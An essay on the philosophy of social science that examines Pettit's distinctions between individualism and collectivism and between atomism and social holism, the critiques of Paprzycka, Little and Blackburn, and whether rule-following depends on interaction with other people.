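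Insisting on microfoundations can also do harm. The philosopher Julian Reiss observes that prices tend to rise when the money supply grows, and that this can happen through many different individual-level mechanisms. An explanation that builds in one mechanism will not cover cases that involve another. Simon Wren-Lewis, a macroeconomist, argued in 2007 that his field had begun to leave features of real economies out of its models because nobody had yet derived them from microeconomic theory. He thought economists had become stricter about a model's internal consistency and less strict about its fit with the data. In such a case, insisting on microfoundations delays the discovery of things that researchers could already have observed.

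Van Bouwel nevertheless wants the search for microfoundations to continue, because it can connect findings about different parts of society and help justify causal claims. For example, Weber's claim that Protestant doctrine contributed to the rise of capitalism becomes more credible if we can show how the doctrine changed what believers valued, how their new values changed the way they worked and saved, and how those habits together produced a different economy.

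Holists who rely on robustness have to accept another reason to study individuals. Nobody can tell from the unemployment rate alone whether it matters who loses a job. In the invented town, a researcher would have to learn that workers in debt are more likely to steal than others, and then find out whether the factory that closed employed many of them. She would need both facts to know whether "unemployment rose" explained the number of thefts well enough or whether she had to say who had lost their jobs.

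## What do Pettit's two distinctions separate, and can the answers be combined freely?

Suppose theft rises after every large round of layoffs. A man who lost his job and then stole something might wonder whether he acted for reasons of his own, or whether a law of society would have made him steal regardless of what he thought and wanted. He could also ask whether he could think at all if he had never dealt with other people. Pettit (1993), in *The common mind*, answers these two questions separately. He argues that human thought needs the resources of a community, but that this dependence does not take away anyone's autonomy.

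Pettit and Jackson (1992), in *Structural explanation in social theory*, draw the same two distinctions and believe that people commonly conflate them. The *vertical* question concerns how individuals relate to the social laws or structures above them. Vertical individualism is the claim that social laws do not override people's agency as described by ordinary psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Pettit calls the denial of this claim *collectivism*. The *horizontal* question concerns how individuals relate to one another. An *atomist* holds that a solitary individual could have the full capacity to think. A *social holist* holds that people depend on interaction with others for this capacity, and not merely causally.

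The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some other authors use "collectivism" to mean the view that explanations citing social properties are indispensable. Pettit accepts many such explanations but rejects collectivism in his own sense. Social holism also differs from explanatory holism, because it concerns what a person needs in order to think.

### Needing other people

Nobody disputes that people depend on others causally. A child nobody ever spoke to would not learn to talk, and an atomist can accept this as easily as he accepts that the child needs food. The holist thinks the capacity to think requires other people in something like the way a chess match requires an opponent. Without an opponent, there is no match for a player's moves to be part of, but the opponent does not *cause* the moves to be part of a match.

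Pettit and Jackson ask whether a person's ability to form concepts depends "logically" on the responses of others. Little (2023), in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, finds this word unclear. It might mean that one cannot *define* the basic traits of human psychology without mentioning society. On that reading, a basic impulse towards reciprocity would refute atomism, because reciprocity implies a relationship with somebody. Or it might mean that people cannot *develop* those traits without society, which is a causal claim.

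*Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (Pettit 2000), a later article, removes some of the unclarity by describing the opposite of atomism as the thesis that people depend "non-causally" on their social relations for their ability to follow rules and act meaningfully. That excludes the reading about development. The reading about definitions does not fit well either. Someone who had never met another person might have an impulse to return favours but no chance to act on it, so we cannot infer from the existence of such an impulse whether a solitary person could think.

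The comparison with chess also suggests why a holist need not be a collectivist. A player needs an opponent to have a match, but the opponent does not choose the player's moves. Similarly, a person might need a community to have beliefs and desires, and still act on them herself.

### Overriding and outflanking

In *Kolektywizm w poziomie*, the Polish translation of a 1998 article, Paprzycka (2013) describes three possible threats to our picture of ourselves as agents. The threat could come from below, if laws about the nervous system turned out to explain our movements and left no role for beliefs and desires. It could come from above, from social laws. Or it could come from the same level, if other people influence us in ways that do not fit ordinary psychology. Pettit's case against collectivism deals mostly with the threat from above, which he thinks could take two forms.

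Social laws would *override* psychological ones if the forces behind them were stronger than people's beliefs and desires. For example, a bank customer might believe that her savings are safe, want to leave them where they are, and see nothing to gain by withdrawing them. If a law of bank runs could override her psychology, she might withdraw them anyway.

Social laws would *outflank* psychological ones if they belonged to a deeper order within which the psychological laws operate. In that case, each customer would still withdraw her savings because of what she believes and wants, but the bank run would have happened more or less regardless of who the customers were.

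Outflanking can make individuals look powerless. Suppose, for example, that a bank has 10,000 customers and fails if 2,000 of them withdraw their savings. After a bad rumour, each customer independently has a 30 per cent chance of panicking. On average 3,000 will withdraw, and there is a negligible chance that fewer than 2,000 will. If the manager calms 500 customers, the expected number falls only to 2,850 and the bank still fails. She would have to calm more than 3,333 to bring the expected number below 2,000. No single customer makes any difference, but the bank fails only because of what customers believe and want, and it would survive if enough of them changed their minds.

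This example also suggests a test, since changing everybody's reasons should change the outcome if a law outflanks people's psychology in this way, but not if it overrides their psychology. Deposit insurance changes every customer's reasons at once, because someone whose savings are guaranteed has much less to gain by reaching the counter first. If insured banks have fewer runs as a result, that is evidence against an overriding law of bank runs.

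In a more troubling kind of outflanking, the social order would shape people's desires themselves. An economy that depends on thrift might turn its members into people who want to save, whatever their parents were like. Even so, each would save because she wanted to. We may then have reason to worry about where people's desires come from, but ordinary psychology would still correctly describe how people act on them.

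Pettit associates collectivism with Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. On this reading, Durkheim took each country's steady suicide rate as a sign of social forces that act on individuals from outside.

A steady suicide rate is weak evidence for a force that overrides anybody's reasons. Suppose each person in a country of 10 million independently has a one in 10,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given year. The expected total is 1,000, and in about 95 per cent of years the total will fall between 938 and 1,062, even though no force keeps it in that range. Differences in the rate between countries, or between religious communities, do need a social explanation. But the explanation may be that people are lonelier in some communities than in others, which affects what they think and want.

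### The case for vertical individualism

One of Pettit's reasons for thinking that social laws leave people's agency intact is that a social law and a psychological explanation need not compete. On Jackson and Pettit's program account, layoffs raise the rate of theft by leaving people short of money, which gives them a reason to steal. The social law therefore holds because people act on their beliefs and desires, so it can hardly show that they don't. Pettit and Jackson conclude, in a passage Little quotes, that we can accept both that individuals are "agent-autonomous" and that they often make little difference to the course of history.

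This argument shows that social laws *can* be compatible with agency, but it doesn't prove that every social law works through people's reasons. A collectivist who says that some unusual law does not would have to explain how the social force reaches people's bodies. A customer walks to the bank because events in her nervous system make her muscles contract. A force that moved her against all her beliefs and desires would have to change those events, and neuroscientists have found no sign of such a force.

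Paprzycka also presents an evolutionary argument, that people who behaved rationally did better than people who could not, so we can expect human beings to be fairly good at acting on their beliefs and desires in normal conditions. She does not reject this argument, but adds that natural selection may also have favoured conformity. A newcomer who copies a group's habits benefits from everything its members have already tried, whereas one who works out her own way may fail. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, have shown that the advantage of copying can be considerable.

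The point about conformity weakens the evolutionary argument but does not reverse it. A person may copy others because she believes that they know what they are doing, in which case she is acting on her own belief. We cannot infer from evolution alone how often conformity works this way. Nor can we infer much about large modern societies, which are too recent for natural selection to have adapted us to them.

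Pettit also accepts that social psychologists and sociologists have found apparent counterexamples to ordinary psychology, in which people act against their own beliefs and desires. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, ordinary people followed an experimenter's orders to give another person fake electric shocks that they took to be real and potentially lethal, although they firmly believed that it was wrong to inflict pain. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that people tend to keep to the expected form of a social encounter even when this frustrates their desires. Pettit replies that ordinary psychology describes what people do in favourable conditions, and that findings like these add to it, rather than refute it, because they show which conditions are unfavourable.

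The way we treat perception is a good precedent for this reply. We still believe that people can see what is in front of them, even though they make mistakes in fog. But if every failure counts as a sign of unfavourable conditions, no evidence could count against ordinary psychology. Paprzycka makes this complaint and says that Pettit's strategy risks leaving the theory empty. The reply works reasonably well for Milgram, whose laboratory was an unusual place, but less well for Goffman, who was describing everyday life and thought that social expectations shape what people do under normal conditions.

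### Acting on someone else's desire

Paprzycka proposes that in normal conditions people sometimes act on their own desires and sometimes on the desires of others, without having any desire of their own to do what the others want. When John lends his boss his car because the boss asked, an individualist explains this by John's desire to please his boss. But suppose you are reading on a park bench and a stranger asks you to move over. You move, hardly looking up from your book. According to Paprzycka, it is far from obvious that you had any desire to grant the request, and the natural explanation is simply that the stranger asked.

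The individualist has an argument that seems decisive. If you had not wanted to move, you would not have moved. You did move, so you must have wanted to. Paprzycka replies that "did not want to move" has two meanings:

- you had no desire to move, which is compatible with not caring either way;
- you had a desire *not* to move.

The argument requires the first meaning, on which someone without any desire to move would have stayed put. But the cases that make its first premise look obvious are of the second kind, in which you were in a bad mood, or the stranger looked suspicious, and so you wanted to stay where you were. These cases show that a contrary desire can stop you from moving, but not that you needed a desire of your own in order to move.

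She gives a similar answer to an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith holds that to have a motive is to have a goal, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire, so every motive involves a desire. Paprzycka points out that Smith does not specify *whose* desire it has to be. My wish that you pick up a piece of paper is also a state that the world has to fit, and you satisfy it by picking the paper up.

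Pettit could answer by appealing to background desires. He and Smith had argued in 1990 that a desire can play its part in an action without being at the front of the person's mind. In Paprzycka's example, a bus passenger who does not care where she stands moves when asked. Perhaps she has a standing desire to get along with strangers, which would explain why she moves a step to the left but would refuse to get off the bus in the rain. Paprzycka objects that insisting on background desires comes close to saying that, for every possible state of affairs, we want either it or its opposite. That doesn't seem to follow, since one general desire to be obliging could cover thousands of small requests. Still, the individualist should have some evidence for this desire besides the fact that his theory needs it. If people who care nothing for strangers make room on the bus just as readily as everyone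 else, Paprzycka's explanation looks better.

Another answer open to Pettit is that a request is not a social law. When the passenger moves, one person's desire has affected another person's behaviour, and no force from above has overridden anybody. Paprzycka is aware of this gap but only outlines an argument to close it. She suggests that social laws might fit better with a psychology in which people often do what others want. Her example is a theory on which rulers with a strong appetite for power keep their positions and the others lose them. If rulers without that appetite also behave as those around them expect a ruler to behave, fewer of them will lose their positions than the theory predicts. One could test this, at least in principle.

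This second answer protects vertical individualism as a claim about social laws. It does less to defend the picture of human beings that Pettit wanted to protect, in which people act in the service of their own beliefs and desires. If Paprzycka is right about the park bench, that picture is incomplete even if no social law overrides anyone.

### Freedom and explanatory priority

Little objects that the vertical distinction mixes up two questions: whether individuals are free to depart from what a social structure prescribes, and whether explanations at the level of individuals are more fundamental than those at the level of society. Little calls these "really quite different questions" and thinks that only the second matters much for sociologists.

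He is right that they differ. A historian could believe that every French peasant in 1789 acted freely and still think that the weakness of the state explains the revolution better than anything about the peasants. But Pettit and Jackson can reply that they rely on this difference. They accept that individuals are autonomous and say that the best way to study society is often "from the top down". They could not hold both views if they thought that autonomy settles which explanation comes first.

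Pettit could also reject the word "freedom". As he understands it, the vertical question is how far people are rational in their beliefs and desires and in the actions that result from them. A customer who believes her bank is about to fail may be unable to stop herself from withdrawing her savings, and in that sense she is not free to act otherwise. But she is still acting on her beliefs and desires, so no social law has overridden her psychology.

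So the vertical question does matter to sociologists. Researchers who interview people about their motives, or who model them as choosing what they think best, assume that motives affect behaviour. If social forces regularly overrode motives, much of this research would be worthless.

Little's objection does apply to the way Pettit and Jackson use the word "collectivism". They describe the claim that individuals often make little difference to history as part of the "true and attractive core" of collectivism, but a vertical individualist can accept that claim. Pettit uses clearer terms in a later encyclopedia article, *Individualism versus Collectivism* (2015). There, *hard* collectivism is the view that social laws and forces undermine the image of human beings as autonomous agents, while *soft* collectivism is only the view that human agency is less central than common sense suggests. Individualists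 have to reject the hard version but can accept the soft one.

Little also complains that Pettit and Jackson say almost nothing about institutions. Their examples are mostly correlations, for instance between poverty and delinquency. He prefers the example of Southwest Airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights in December 2022. Employees and unions had warned for years that the company's software was inadequate, but replacing it was expensive and the executives were under pressure to report good quarterly results. Little thinks organizations like this one have causal powers of their own, and that an account based on correlations misses them.

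This may be a fair criticism of their account of structural explanation, but it does not count against vertical individualism. Nothing in the story suggests that a force overrode anybody's reasons. An executive who wants a good quarterly result has a reason to put off buying new software, and another executive in the same position would probably have done the same. The airline's structure had its effect by giving people these reasons.

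### Four combinations

Since each question has two answers, there are four possible positions:

| | Vertical individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| **Atomism** | Thomas Hobbes, on a common reading | No clear example |
| **Social holism** | Pettit's "holistic individualism" | Peter Winch, with a large qualification |

Little calls Hobbes an atomist because Hobbes describes people in a state of nature as having fully formed minds before they have a society. Little does not discuss Hobbes's answer to the vertical question. But in Hobbes's theory people agree to set up a state because they fear one another and want safety, which fits vertical individualism well.

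The British philosopher Peter Winch is harder to place. Pettit finds two relevant theses in Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). The first is social holism, the view that people depend non-causally on their social relations for the ability to act meaningfully. The second is that methodological individualism is false *because* of this dependence, since sociological models cannot be explained in terms of individuals' attitudes and relations. Winch therefore rejects one kind of individualism, a thesis about explanation. He does not say that social forces override people's reasons, and he would probably have disliked the idea, because he puts so much weight on understanding the point of what people do. On a strict reading of the table, he belongs in the cell next to Pettit's name or in none.

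Winch's reasoning is still useful as an example of how someone can move from holism to rejecting individualism. Pettit thinks this step is a mistake. He finds Winch's claims about individual agents persuasive, but he thinks only some of Winch's claims about society are sound and none are well established.

Atomism and collectivism can be consistently combined, though the combination may lack a well-known defender. There could be people who were all capable of learning to think on a desert island, but who are subject to a crowd force. Whenever more than a thousand of them gather in one place, the force makes them march, whatever they want. Atomism is true of these people because they do not need one another in order to think, and collectivism is true of them because a social law sometimes overrides what they think.

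Little's own view, which he calls *methodological localism*, fits only partly into the table. He holds that social arrangements influence people without determining what they do, so he rejects the strong form of collectivism. He also says he is not an atomist, because he thinks people are socially constituted, but he means this as a causal claim, which an atomist in Pettit's sense can accept. To place Little in the lower row, we would need to know whether he thinks an adult with the same brain and abilities, but no history of dealing with others, would be unable to think.

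The two distinctions therefore allow every combination, since no answer to one question logically commits anyone to an answer to the other. They may still affect each other in practice. If people need a community to have concepts, then a community that lacks a certain concept limits what its members can want. For example, nobody can want to be a bishop in a society that has never had the idea of a church. This limit restricts which desires people can have, but it does not stop them from acting on the desires they do have.

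### Supervenience without agency

Ontological individualism, as Epstein defines it, does not require individuals to act for reasons, so it seems that someone could accept it and reject vertical individualism. This inference is drawn from the two definitions, and Pettit does not argue for it himself, so it needs testing on an example.

Suppose there is a law that whenever more than a tenth of a town's workers are unemployed, a hundred residents leave and never return. They believe that they will be worse off elsewhere and they want to stay, but their legs carry them away. Vertical individualism is false in this world. Yet facts about individuals still fix how many people live in the town, which houses stand empty and whether the school has any pupils. There could not be another world in which exactly the same people did exactly the same things but the town kept its population. So the social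 force overrides people's reasons, and these social facts nevertheless supervene on facts about individuals. (Theft would have been a worse example. Someone whose hand takes a watch without any intention on her part has not stolen it.)

Pettit remarks that collectivists deny the supervenience of certain social laws, which may seem to commit them to rejecting ontological individualism after all. Imagine a second world in which the same hundred people leave town with the same thoughts and movements, but because of an extraordinary coincidence in their nervous systems, and no law drove them out. If "a social law drove them out" is a social fact, then the two worlds differ in a social fact without differing in what any individual thought or did.

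Whether this refutes the inference depends on what ontological individualism covers. If it covers only particular facts, such as the size of a town or the result of an election, the coincidence is compatible with it, because both towns have lost a hundred people. If it also covers laws, the answer depends on what a law is. Followers of David Hume think a law is nothing more than a pattern in what happens. On their view, two worlds with the same complete history have the same laws, so the second world as described is impossible and the law about unemployment supervenes on what happens. Other philosophers think a law makes things happen and is more than the resulting pattern. They would have to say a collectivist who believes in the law about unemployment cannot accept an ontological individualism that covers laws.

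Pettit's remark is easier to reconcile with the inference if we read it as being about how laws relate to other laws. The law about unemployment does not follow from how people ordinarily act on their beliefs and desires. Two worlds could share all the laws of ordinary psychology, as they apply in normal conditions, while only one has the law about unemployment. A collectivist can therefore deny that social laws supervene on psychological laws and still agree that facts about individuals fix the particular social facts.

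Vertical individualism does not entail ontological individualism either. In both cases of Epstein's storm example, everyone acts on ordinary beliefs and desires that no social force overrides, so vertical individualism is true. But the facts about individuals do not determine how much the governments owe.

Pettit and Jackson also believe something close to ontological individualism. In a passage that Little quotes, they say that social facts "obtain or largely obtain" in virtue of a number of people's attitudes and the effects of those attitudes. The word "largely" allows for a debt that depends partly on the weather. Epstein's opponents could not allow for such a debt if they claimed that people's attitudes and their effects fix every social fact completely.

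### Is the individualistic base already social?

Social holism seems to revive the worry that ontological individualism is circular. If nobody can have beliefs and desires without interacting with others, then even a supervenience base made up of individuals' attitudes depends on something social.

How serious this is depends on which social facts people need in order to think. If they need only other people who respond to them, for example by agreeing with them or correcting them, then an individualist who accepts relations between individuals in the supervenience base can include those responses. She has to give up the idea that each person's thoughts depend on that person alone, but global supervenience does not require that idea.

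Someone might object that only a thinker can correct people, so that Ann's ability to think depends on Ben's corrections and Ben's ability to correct her depends on Ann. This circle does not matter for supervenience, because if two worlds match in everything Ann and Ben think and do, they match in this mutual dependence too. It matters more to someone who wants to replace supervenience with grounding, since grounding is not supposed to be circular. She would have to say either that the interactions ground the thoughts or that some simpler behaviour, which does not yet involve thought, grounds both.

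The problem becomes harder if thinking requires institutions. In an example from Winch that Pettit quotes, N votes in a parliamentary election. To do so, N must live in a society with certain political institutions and must understand how his action relates to the government that takes office afterwards. If N's intention to vote could not exist without a parliament, then a base that includes this intention already includes the fact that there is a parliament.

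An individualist can reply that N's intention requires only the *idea* of a parliament, just as a customer can have beliefs about a bank that is really a swindler's front. Winch's example therefore gives the individualist a reason to exclude the act of voting from the base, as Currie did, but no reason to exclude N's intention.

The idea of a parliament may depend on a shared language, which is a social phenomenon. If so, the base does include something social, and ontological individualists would need simpler facts about individuals to explain what makes it true that people share a language. But the thesis would still be a substantial claim about most of social life. Even if we assume that the members of a community speak the same language, it remains an open question whether what they think and do determines who owns a house, how much a government owes and whether a bank has failed.

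## Does a person's ability to think depend on other people?

Pettit uses "social holism" for the view, which atomists reject, that people's capacity to think depends non-causally on their interaction with one another. In *Defining and Defending Social Holism* (1998), he wanted a definition that made this claim neither trivial nor absurd, which takes some care because the slogan "we need other people in order to think" can easily be either.

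### What the holist claims

Nobody could be a judge or a politician without other people, but this is trivial, since both are positions in a society. Pettit contrasts these identities, which a person can do without, with being a rule-follower, which matters far more to being human.

A creature can have beliefs without belonging to a community. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food. He accepts a functionalist account, on which a belief is roughly a state that guides a creature's actions towards what it wants. On this account, the pigeon believes that the door is triangular, and so would a simple robot that did the same job. Pettit is interested in a more demanding capacity, which involves asking whether the door is triangular and trying to answer correctly, while knowing that one might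 fail. We can say that the pigeon made a mistake if it pecks at a square door, but it cannot set out to avoid such mistakes by attending more closely to what counts as a triangle.

Pettit explains the non-causal kind of dependence by comparing it with immunity. A vaccine causes a person to be immune, but the antibodies in her blood *constitute* her immunity, because being immune consists in having them. She stays immune if somebody throws away the rest of the vaccine, but not if she loses the antibodies. An atomist can accept that other people cause a person's ability to think, as a vaccine causes immunity, so the holist has to show that other people constitute that ability, as antibodies constitute immunity.

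Pettit's holist also says that a person's ability to think depends on interaction between people, such as one person correcting another, and not just on other people's existence. The interaction doesn't have to involve any particular people. Some properties depend on other people without any interaction. Ann can be the tallest person in her town without having met anyone else there, and she stops being the tallest if a taller stranger moves in, whether or not she notices. It is hard to believe that her ability to think could come and go in this way.

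Pettit presents holism as a contingent truth about human beings, so a Martian might be able to think alone even if we cannot. The comparison with immunity also shows that one thing can constitute a capacity in us without being the only thing that could. Another animal might resist the same disease because the virus cannot get through its skin. Atomism must then be a claim about human beings as well, or the two sides would not be disagreeing.

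### The rule-following argument

Winch defended holism by arguing that since social relations exist only through people's ideas, and ideas are internally related, social relations must be internal too. Two things are internally related if what they are like guarantees that the relation holds. The weights of two stones guarantee that one is heavier than the other, but nothing about the stones guarantees that one lies to the left of the other. Ideas do have internal relations, since being red rules out being yellow. But Pettit replies that a person could have many connected ideas, including the idea of other people, and still be the only person around.

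The argument that Pettit prefers, which Winch also sketched, comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it is to follow a rule, which Saul Kripke made famous again with a commentary in 1982. Pettit illustrates it with the word "regular", as we apply it to shapes. One can set it out like this:

1. To think that a shape is regular, Ann must be trying to follow a rule about which shapes count as regular, and she must be able to get it wrong.
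2. She cannot follow every rule by consulting a definition, so she must learn some rules from examples.
3. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
4. Ann is disposed to go on from the examples in one way rather than another, and this picks out one rule.
5. If her own disposition were the only standard, whatever seemed regular to her would be regular, and she could not get it wrong.
6. Other people's corrections give her a standard that her own response can fail to meet.
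7. So Ann depends on interaction with other people for the ability to think that a shape is regular.

Geometry books do define a regular polygon, as one whose sides are all equal and whose angles are all equal. But someone who uses this definition still has to recognise which sides are equal. Pettit makes the same point about the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. After the first two, each is the sum of the two before it:

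*x*ₙ = *x*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ₋₂

This formula is useful only to someone who already knows what counts as a sum, as two and as coming before. Definitions must eventually end in properties that a person can recognise without a definition. Pettit calls these properties *basic*, and thinks being regular in shape is basic for most of us, even if it is not for a geometer.

Suppose, then, that Ann learned the word from a square, an equilateral triangle and a circle. At least three rules fit all of these examples but disagree about other shapes:

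| A shape is "regular" if | Slanted parallelogram with unequal sides | Tall isosceles triangle | Symmetrical five-pointed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| it looks the same after some turn short of a full one | regular | not regular | regular |
| one half mirrors the other | not regular | regular | regular |
| it has no dents | regular | regular | not regular |

More examples would eliminate some rules but never all the unwanted ones. If Ann still has ten shapes to sort, she could sort them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and her three examples are logically compatible with every one.

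After a few examples, Ann finds some new shapes similar to the old ones and others not, so in practice she does not hesitate among 1,024 possibilities. Similarly, a dog that has learned to expect an outing when it hears "walk" also responds when a stranger says the word. Pettit thinks that this disposition explains how a few examples can make one rule stand out. But Kripke argued that a disposition is not enough, because it determines only what Ann *will* say about the star, whereas a rule "should tell me what I ought to do in each new instance".

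If only her disposition settled what she ought to say, she could call the star regular or not and be correct either way. Pettit says her remark would then be more like a baptism ("This too I call 'regular'!") than a description. Nobody could learn anything about the star from it, since it would not rule anything out.

### What correction adds

Suppose Ann calls a floor tile regular and Ben says it isn't. They could conclude that they use the word differently, in which case neither has made a mistake. Pettit argues that people who teach and learn from one another cannot regularly respond like this. Someone who teaches a child to recognise edible plants, or to make a tool, has to assume that there is a common pattern for both to find. If teacher and pupil are both generally competent and still disagree about a particular case, they will suppose that one of them has missed something.

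They then need to explain the mistake. Pettit mentions that it may come from a *restriction* of the evidence, as when somebody stands too far away, or a *distortion* in how a person perceives it, as in colour blindness. Ann may walk over to the tile and find that one side is slightly shorter than the others. She can now distinguish a tile that is regular from one that merely looks regular from the doorway.

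When there is no obvious explanation, people can ask what others think. If five people each have an 80 per cent chance of judging a tile correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. Ann wants to find out about the tile, so she has a reason to defer to the majority even if she does not care about fitting in. If people never agree, they may leave the case undecided or decide that the property is vague, as baldness is.

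Pettit ties a basic property to how things look to competent people in ideal conditions, when no restriction or distortion affects them. If the majority's disposition alone settled what is regular, the majority could never be wrong, and the difficulty would only move from the individual to the group. On Pettit's account a group can be wrong, because its actual conditions may be worse than ideal without its members knowing it. His example is violet, which a 2021 study found to be rare in paintings before the 1860s. One suggested explanation is that human colour vision has changed, so that earlier generations missed the colour. Whether or not this happened, it illustrates how everyone could be wrong.

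The philosopher Alexander Miller raises a different worry, that an account like Pettit's may already assume what it is meant to explain. Ann can accept Ben's correction only if she recognises that he is talking about the same tile and disagrees with her about it, and recognising these things seems to be a kind of thinking. Pettit replies that people need not spell out such assumptions to themselves, as long as they are disposed to act as if the assumptions were true. For example, a small child can look again when her mother frowns without having a theory of error.

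This reply is reasonable for the child's second look, but Pettit also relies on an earlier stage, when people hunt and gather together. To plan a search for a certain kind of plant, they must be able to form beliefs about the kind, not just about individual plants. A creature with such beliefs already seems to be thinking to some degree before anybody corrects it. This is a difficulty for the view that correction makes thinking possible, but it does not help the atomist much, because hunting and gathering together is also a form of interaction.

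### Could a person correct herself?

Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that a person could think without depending on other people. A girl who has survived alone on an island since infancy might, for example, sort shells into regular and irregular ones. One evening she puts a shell on the regular pile, but at noon the next day she sees that its edge is chipped and moves it. After this happens several times, she stops trusting the judgements she makes at dusk. Without anyone correcting her, she has learned to tell a shell that is regular from one that only seems so.

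Pettit accepts that such a person is logically possible, and criticises Winch for writing as though he had ruled her out. In the 2023 paper he calls the case conceivable but "hardly robustly likely", meaning that a solitary creature would need a good deal of luck to develop the habit. He adds that the property she tracks might be peculiar to her. If the girl cannot tell red from green, for example, comparing her responses at noon and dusk will not reveal this, because they are the same. Other people would soon notice, but by herself she might sort shells by a property that covers both red and green, and make no mistake by that standard.

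So other people do give the girl a shared rule, which she could not get alone. But a rule that only she follows is still a rule, and Blackburn's case requires no more than that.

Pettit falls back on the claim that, in our species, other people provide the checks. In support, he points out that we can often tell what rule somebody is following without collecting evidence and generalising from it. A few minutes' conversation is usually enough for Ann to know what Ben means by "regular". Pettit thinks that this ability presupposes a common practice of correction. An atomist could instead attribute it to our similar eyes and brains, which may well lead Ann and Ben to go on from the same examples in the same way, even if each has a private standard. Pettit grants that people who succeed in acting together must be disposed to respond to the world in broadly similar ways.

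Blackburn's objection therefore refutes the view that *every* rule-follower must have had company, but leaves open whether human beings need company to follow rules. The answer depends partly on how children learn, so thought experiments alone can't settle it.

### The castaway and the brain in a vat

A person who becomes isolated after a normal upbringing is a bigger problem for Pettit, because such people exist. Suppose Ann is shipwrecked at thirty and never sees anyone again. She can obviously still think when she reaches the beach. If her ability to think survives the loss of everyone else, then other people seem to be like the vaccine rather than the antibodies, since immunity disappears when the antibodies do.

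A holist could reply that Ann's *past* interactions constitute her capacity to think. Some things are defined partly by their history. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a perfect copy of a dollar bill is still counterfeit. But this reply has a strange consequence. If lightning struck a swamp and by coincidence produced an exact duplicate of Ann, the duplicate would not be thinking, even though it would build the same shelter and argue with itself in the same way about where to look for water. Some philosophers accept conclusions of this kind, but most people would need a better reason to accept this one than that it saves social holism.

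The holist might appeal instead to Ann's readiness to accept correction. Pettit says that when we follow rules out of habit, we stay in control like a cowboy who strolls behind the herd and steps in only if an animal strays. One could extend this comparison to the island and say that other people still have a standby role in Ann's thinking, because she would take notice if a visitor told her she was wrong. But the girl who grew up alone might be just as ready to listen to a visitor, and so might the duplicate from the swamp. If readiness is enough, actual interaction is not required, which contradicts Pettit's definition.

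In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, a scientist grows a brain in a tank and feeds it signals from a computer. It seems to the brain that it has a body, and that it has parents and teachers who correct its mistakes, but it has never interacted with anyone, except perhaps the scientist. If this brain can think, then the mere appearance of correction can play the same role in thinking as real correction.

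Holism is a contingent claim, so the possibility of such a brain does not refute it. Similarly, a physicalist who says that everything in our world is physical can admit that there might have been ghosts. Still, the brain could learn to distrust its first impressions because of *apparent* corrections, which would affect it exactly as real ones affect a child. The habit that corrections produce seems to make the difference to its thinking, and in an ordinary person, other people usually cause that habit.

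The argument from rule-following thus makes a good case that other people help to constitute Ann's following a *shared* rule. What she and the rest of her town mean by "regular" depends partly on who each of them would say is correcting whom, and no fact about Ann alone could settle it. But the argument shows only that her ability to follow any rule at all depends causally on other people, in that people normally get this ability from one another.

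Pettit would reject this verdict. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, he says he has always been surprised by philosophers who picture human beings as "mental loners", whose competence in thinking is their own achievement even if others elicited it in childhood. In the 2023 paper, he describes how creatures like us could come to follow rules through joint action and teaching, then asks of rule-following, "If not this, what?" But Blackburn's girl provides one answer, that it may consist in checking one's own responses, which most of us learn to do by having other people check them first.

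### Conversation turned inwards

Pettit has since returned to the subject with a different method. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, he imagines "humanoids" who resemble us in every way that does not depend on language. He then supposes that they acquire a simple language for exchanging information, and asks what else they would probably develop. The philosopher David Lewis had explained conventions in a similar way, by starting with people who have none and showing how they would come to drive on the same side of the road.

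In Pettit's example, one humanoid asks another, who is standing on higher ground, what the animal in the distance is. To answer, the second humanoid has to look carefully. She sees that it is a lion and says so, and in the process she learns something she did not know. Once she notices that answering questions is useful in this way, she can start asking herself questions. Pettit regards this as the beginning of deliberate judgement, and thinks of mental activity in general as a social practice that people have internalised.

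Pettit (2025), in *When minds converse*, extends this treatment to six capacities: judgement, reasoning, a reflective kind of perception, and the abilities to endorse norms and values, to hold one another to those values, and to engage with one another as persons. He claims that our minds are special because we can speak, and not the other way round.

The new version covers more of the mind than the 1998 paper does, but is more cautious about dependence. In the abstracts of *Minds that Speak*, the Oxford lectures on which the book draws, Pettit (2019) gives "constitutive dependence" as the theme, and then defends the claim that speaking *ensures* that creatures like us will have these capacities. Something can ensure a result without being necessary for it, as a vaccine can ensure immunity that a patient might have got by catching the disease. Pettit says that speech is "almost certainly"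 necessary for the more social capacities that the lectures cover, which are making commitments, being a person and taking responsibility, but "perhaps not" for judgement, reasoning and perceptual consciousness. Judgement and reasoning are what most people would call thinking, so he concedes a good deal to the atomist.

Internalisation also makes the castaway case less puzzling, since Ann can go on questioning herself alone on the island. But the more completely she has internalised this practice, the less reason there is to say that other people still constitute her ability to think.

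O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, offers a reading of the book that supports a similar conclusion. On this reading, conversation puts *pressure* on speakers to develop the capacities, much as a change in the environment favours certain traits in a species. Suppose one hunter says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle the matter, so each needs to look for evidence and be able to produce it. Conversation would then favour the capacities without being part of them, just as a cold climate favours thick fur without being part of the fur.

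O'Madagain also describes experiments, published with colleagues in 2022, that test whether disagreement has this effect. Children looked for a marble, and some saw two pieces of evidence in succession that conflicted about where it was. Three-year-olds, the youngest children tested, tended to go with whatever they had seen last, without checking further. They were much more likely to look again when they had seen only one piece of evidence and a partner, who had seen conflicting evidence, chose the other location. This is what one would expect if Pettit is right about how human beings learn to judge.

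Great apes, by contrast, reliably checked again when their own evidence conflicted, more often than three-year-olds did, but largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that there may be more than one route to judgement. An animal that double-checks where its prey has gone will eat better than one that follows its latest impression, even if it never talks to others.

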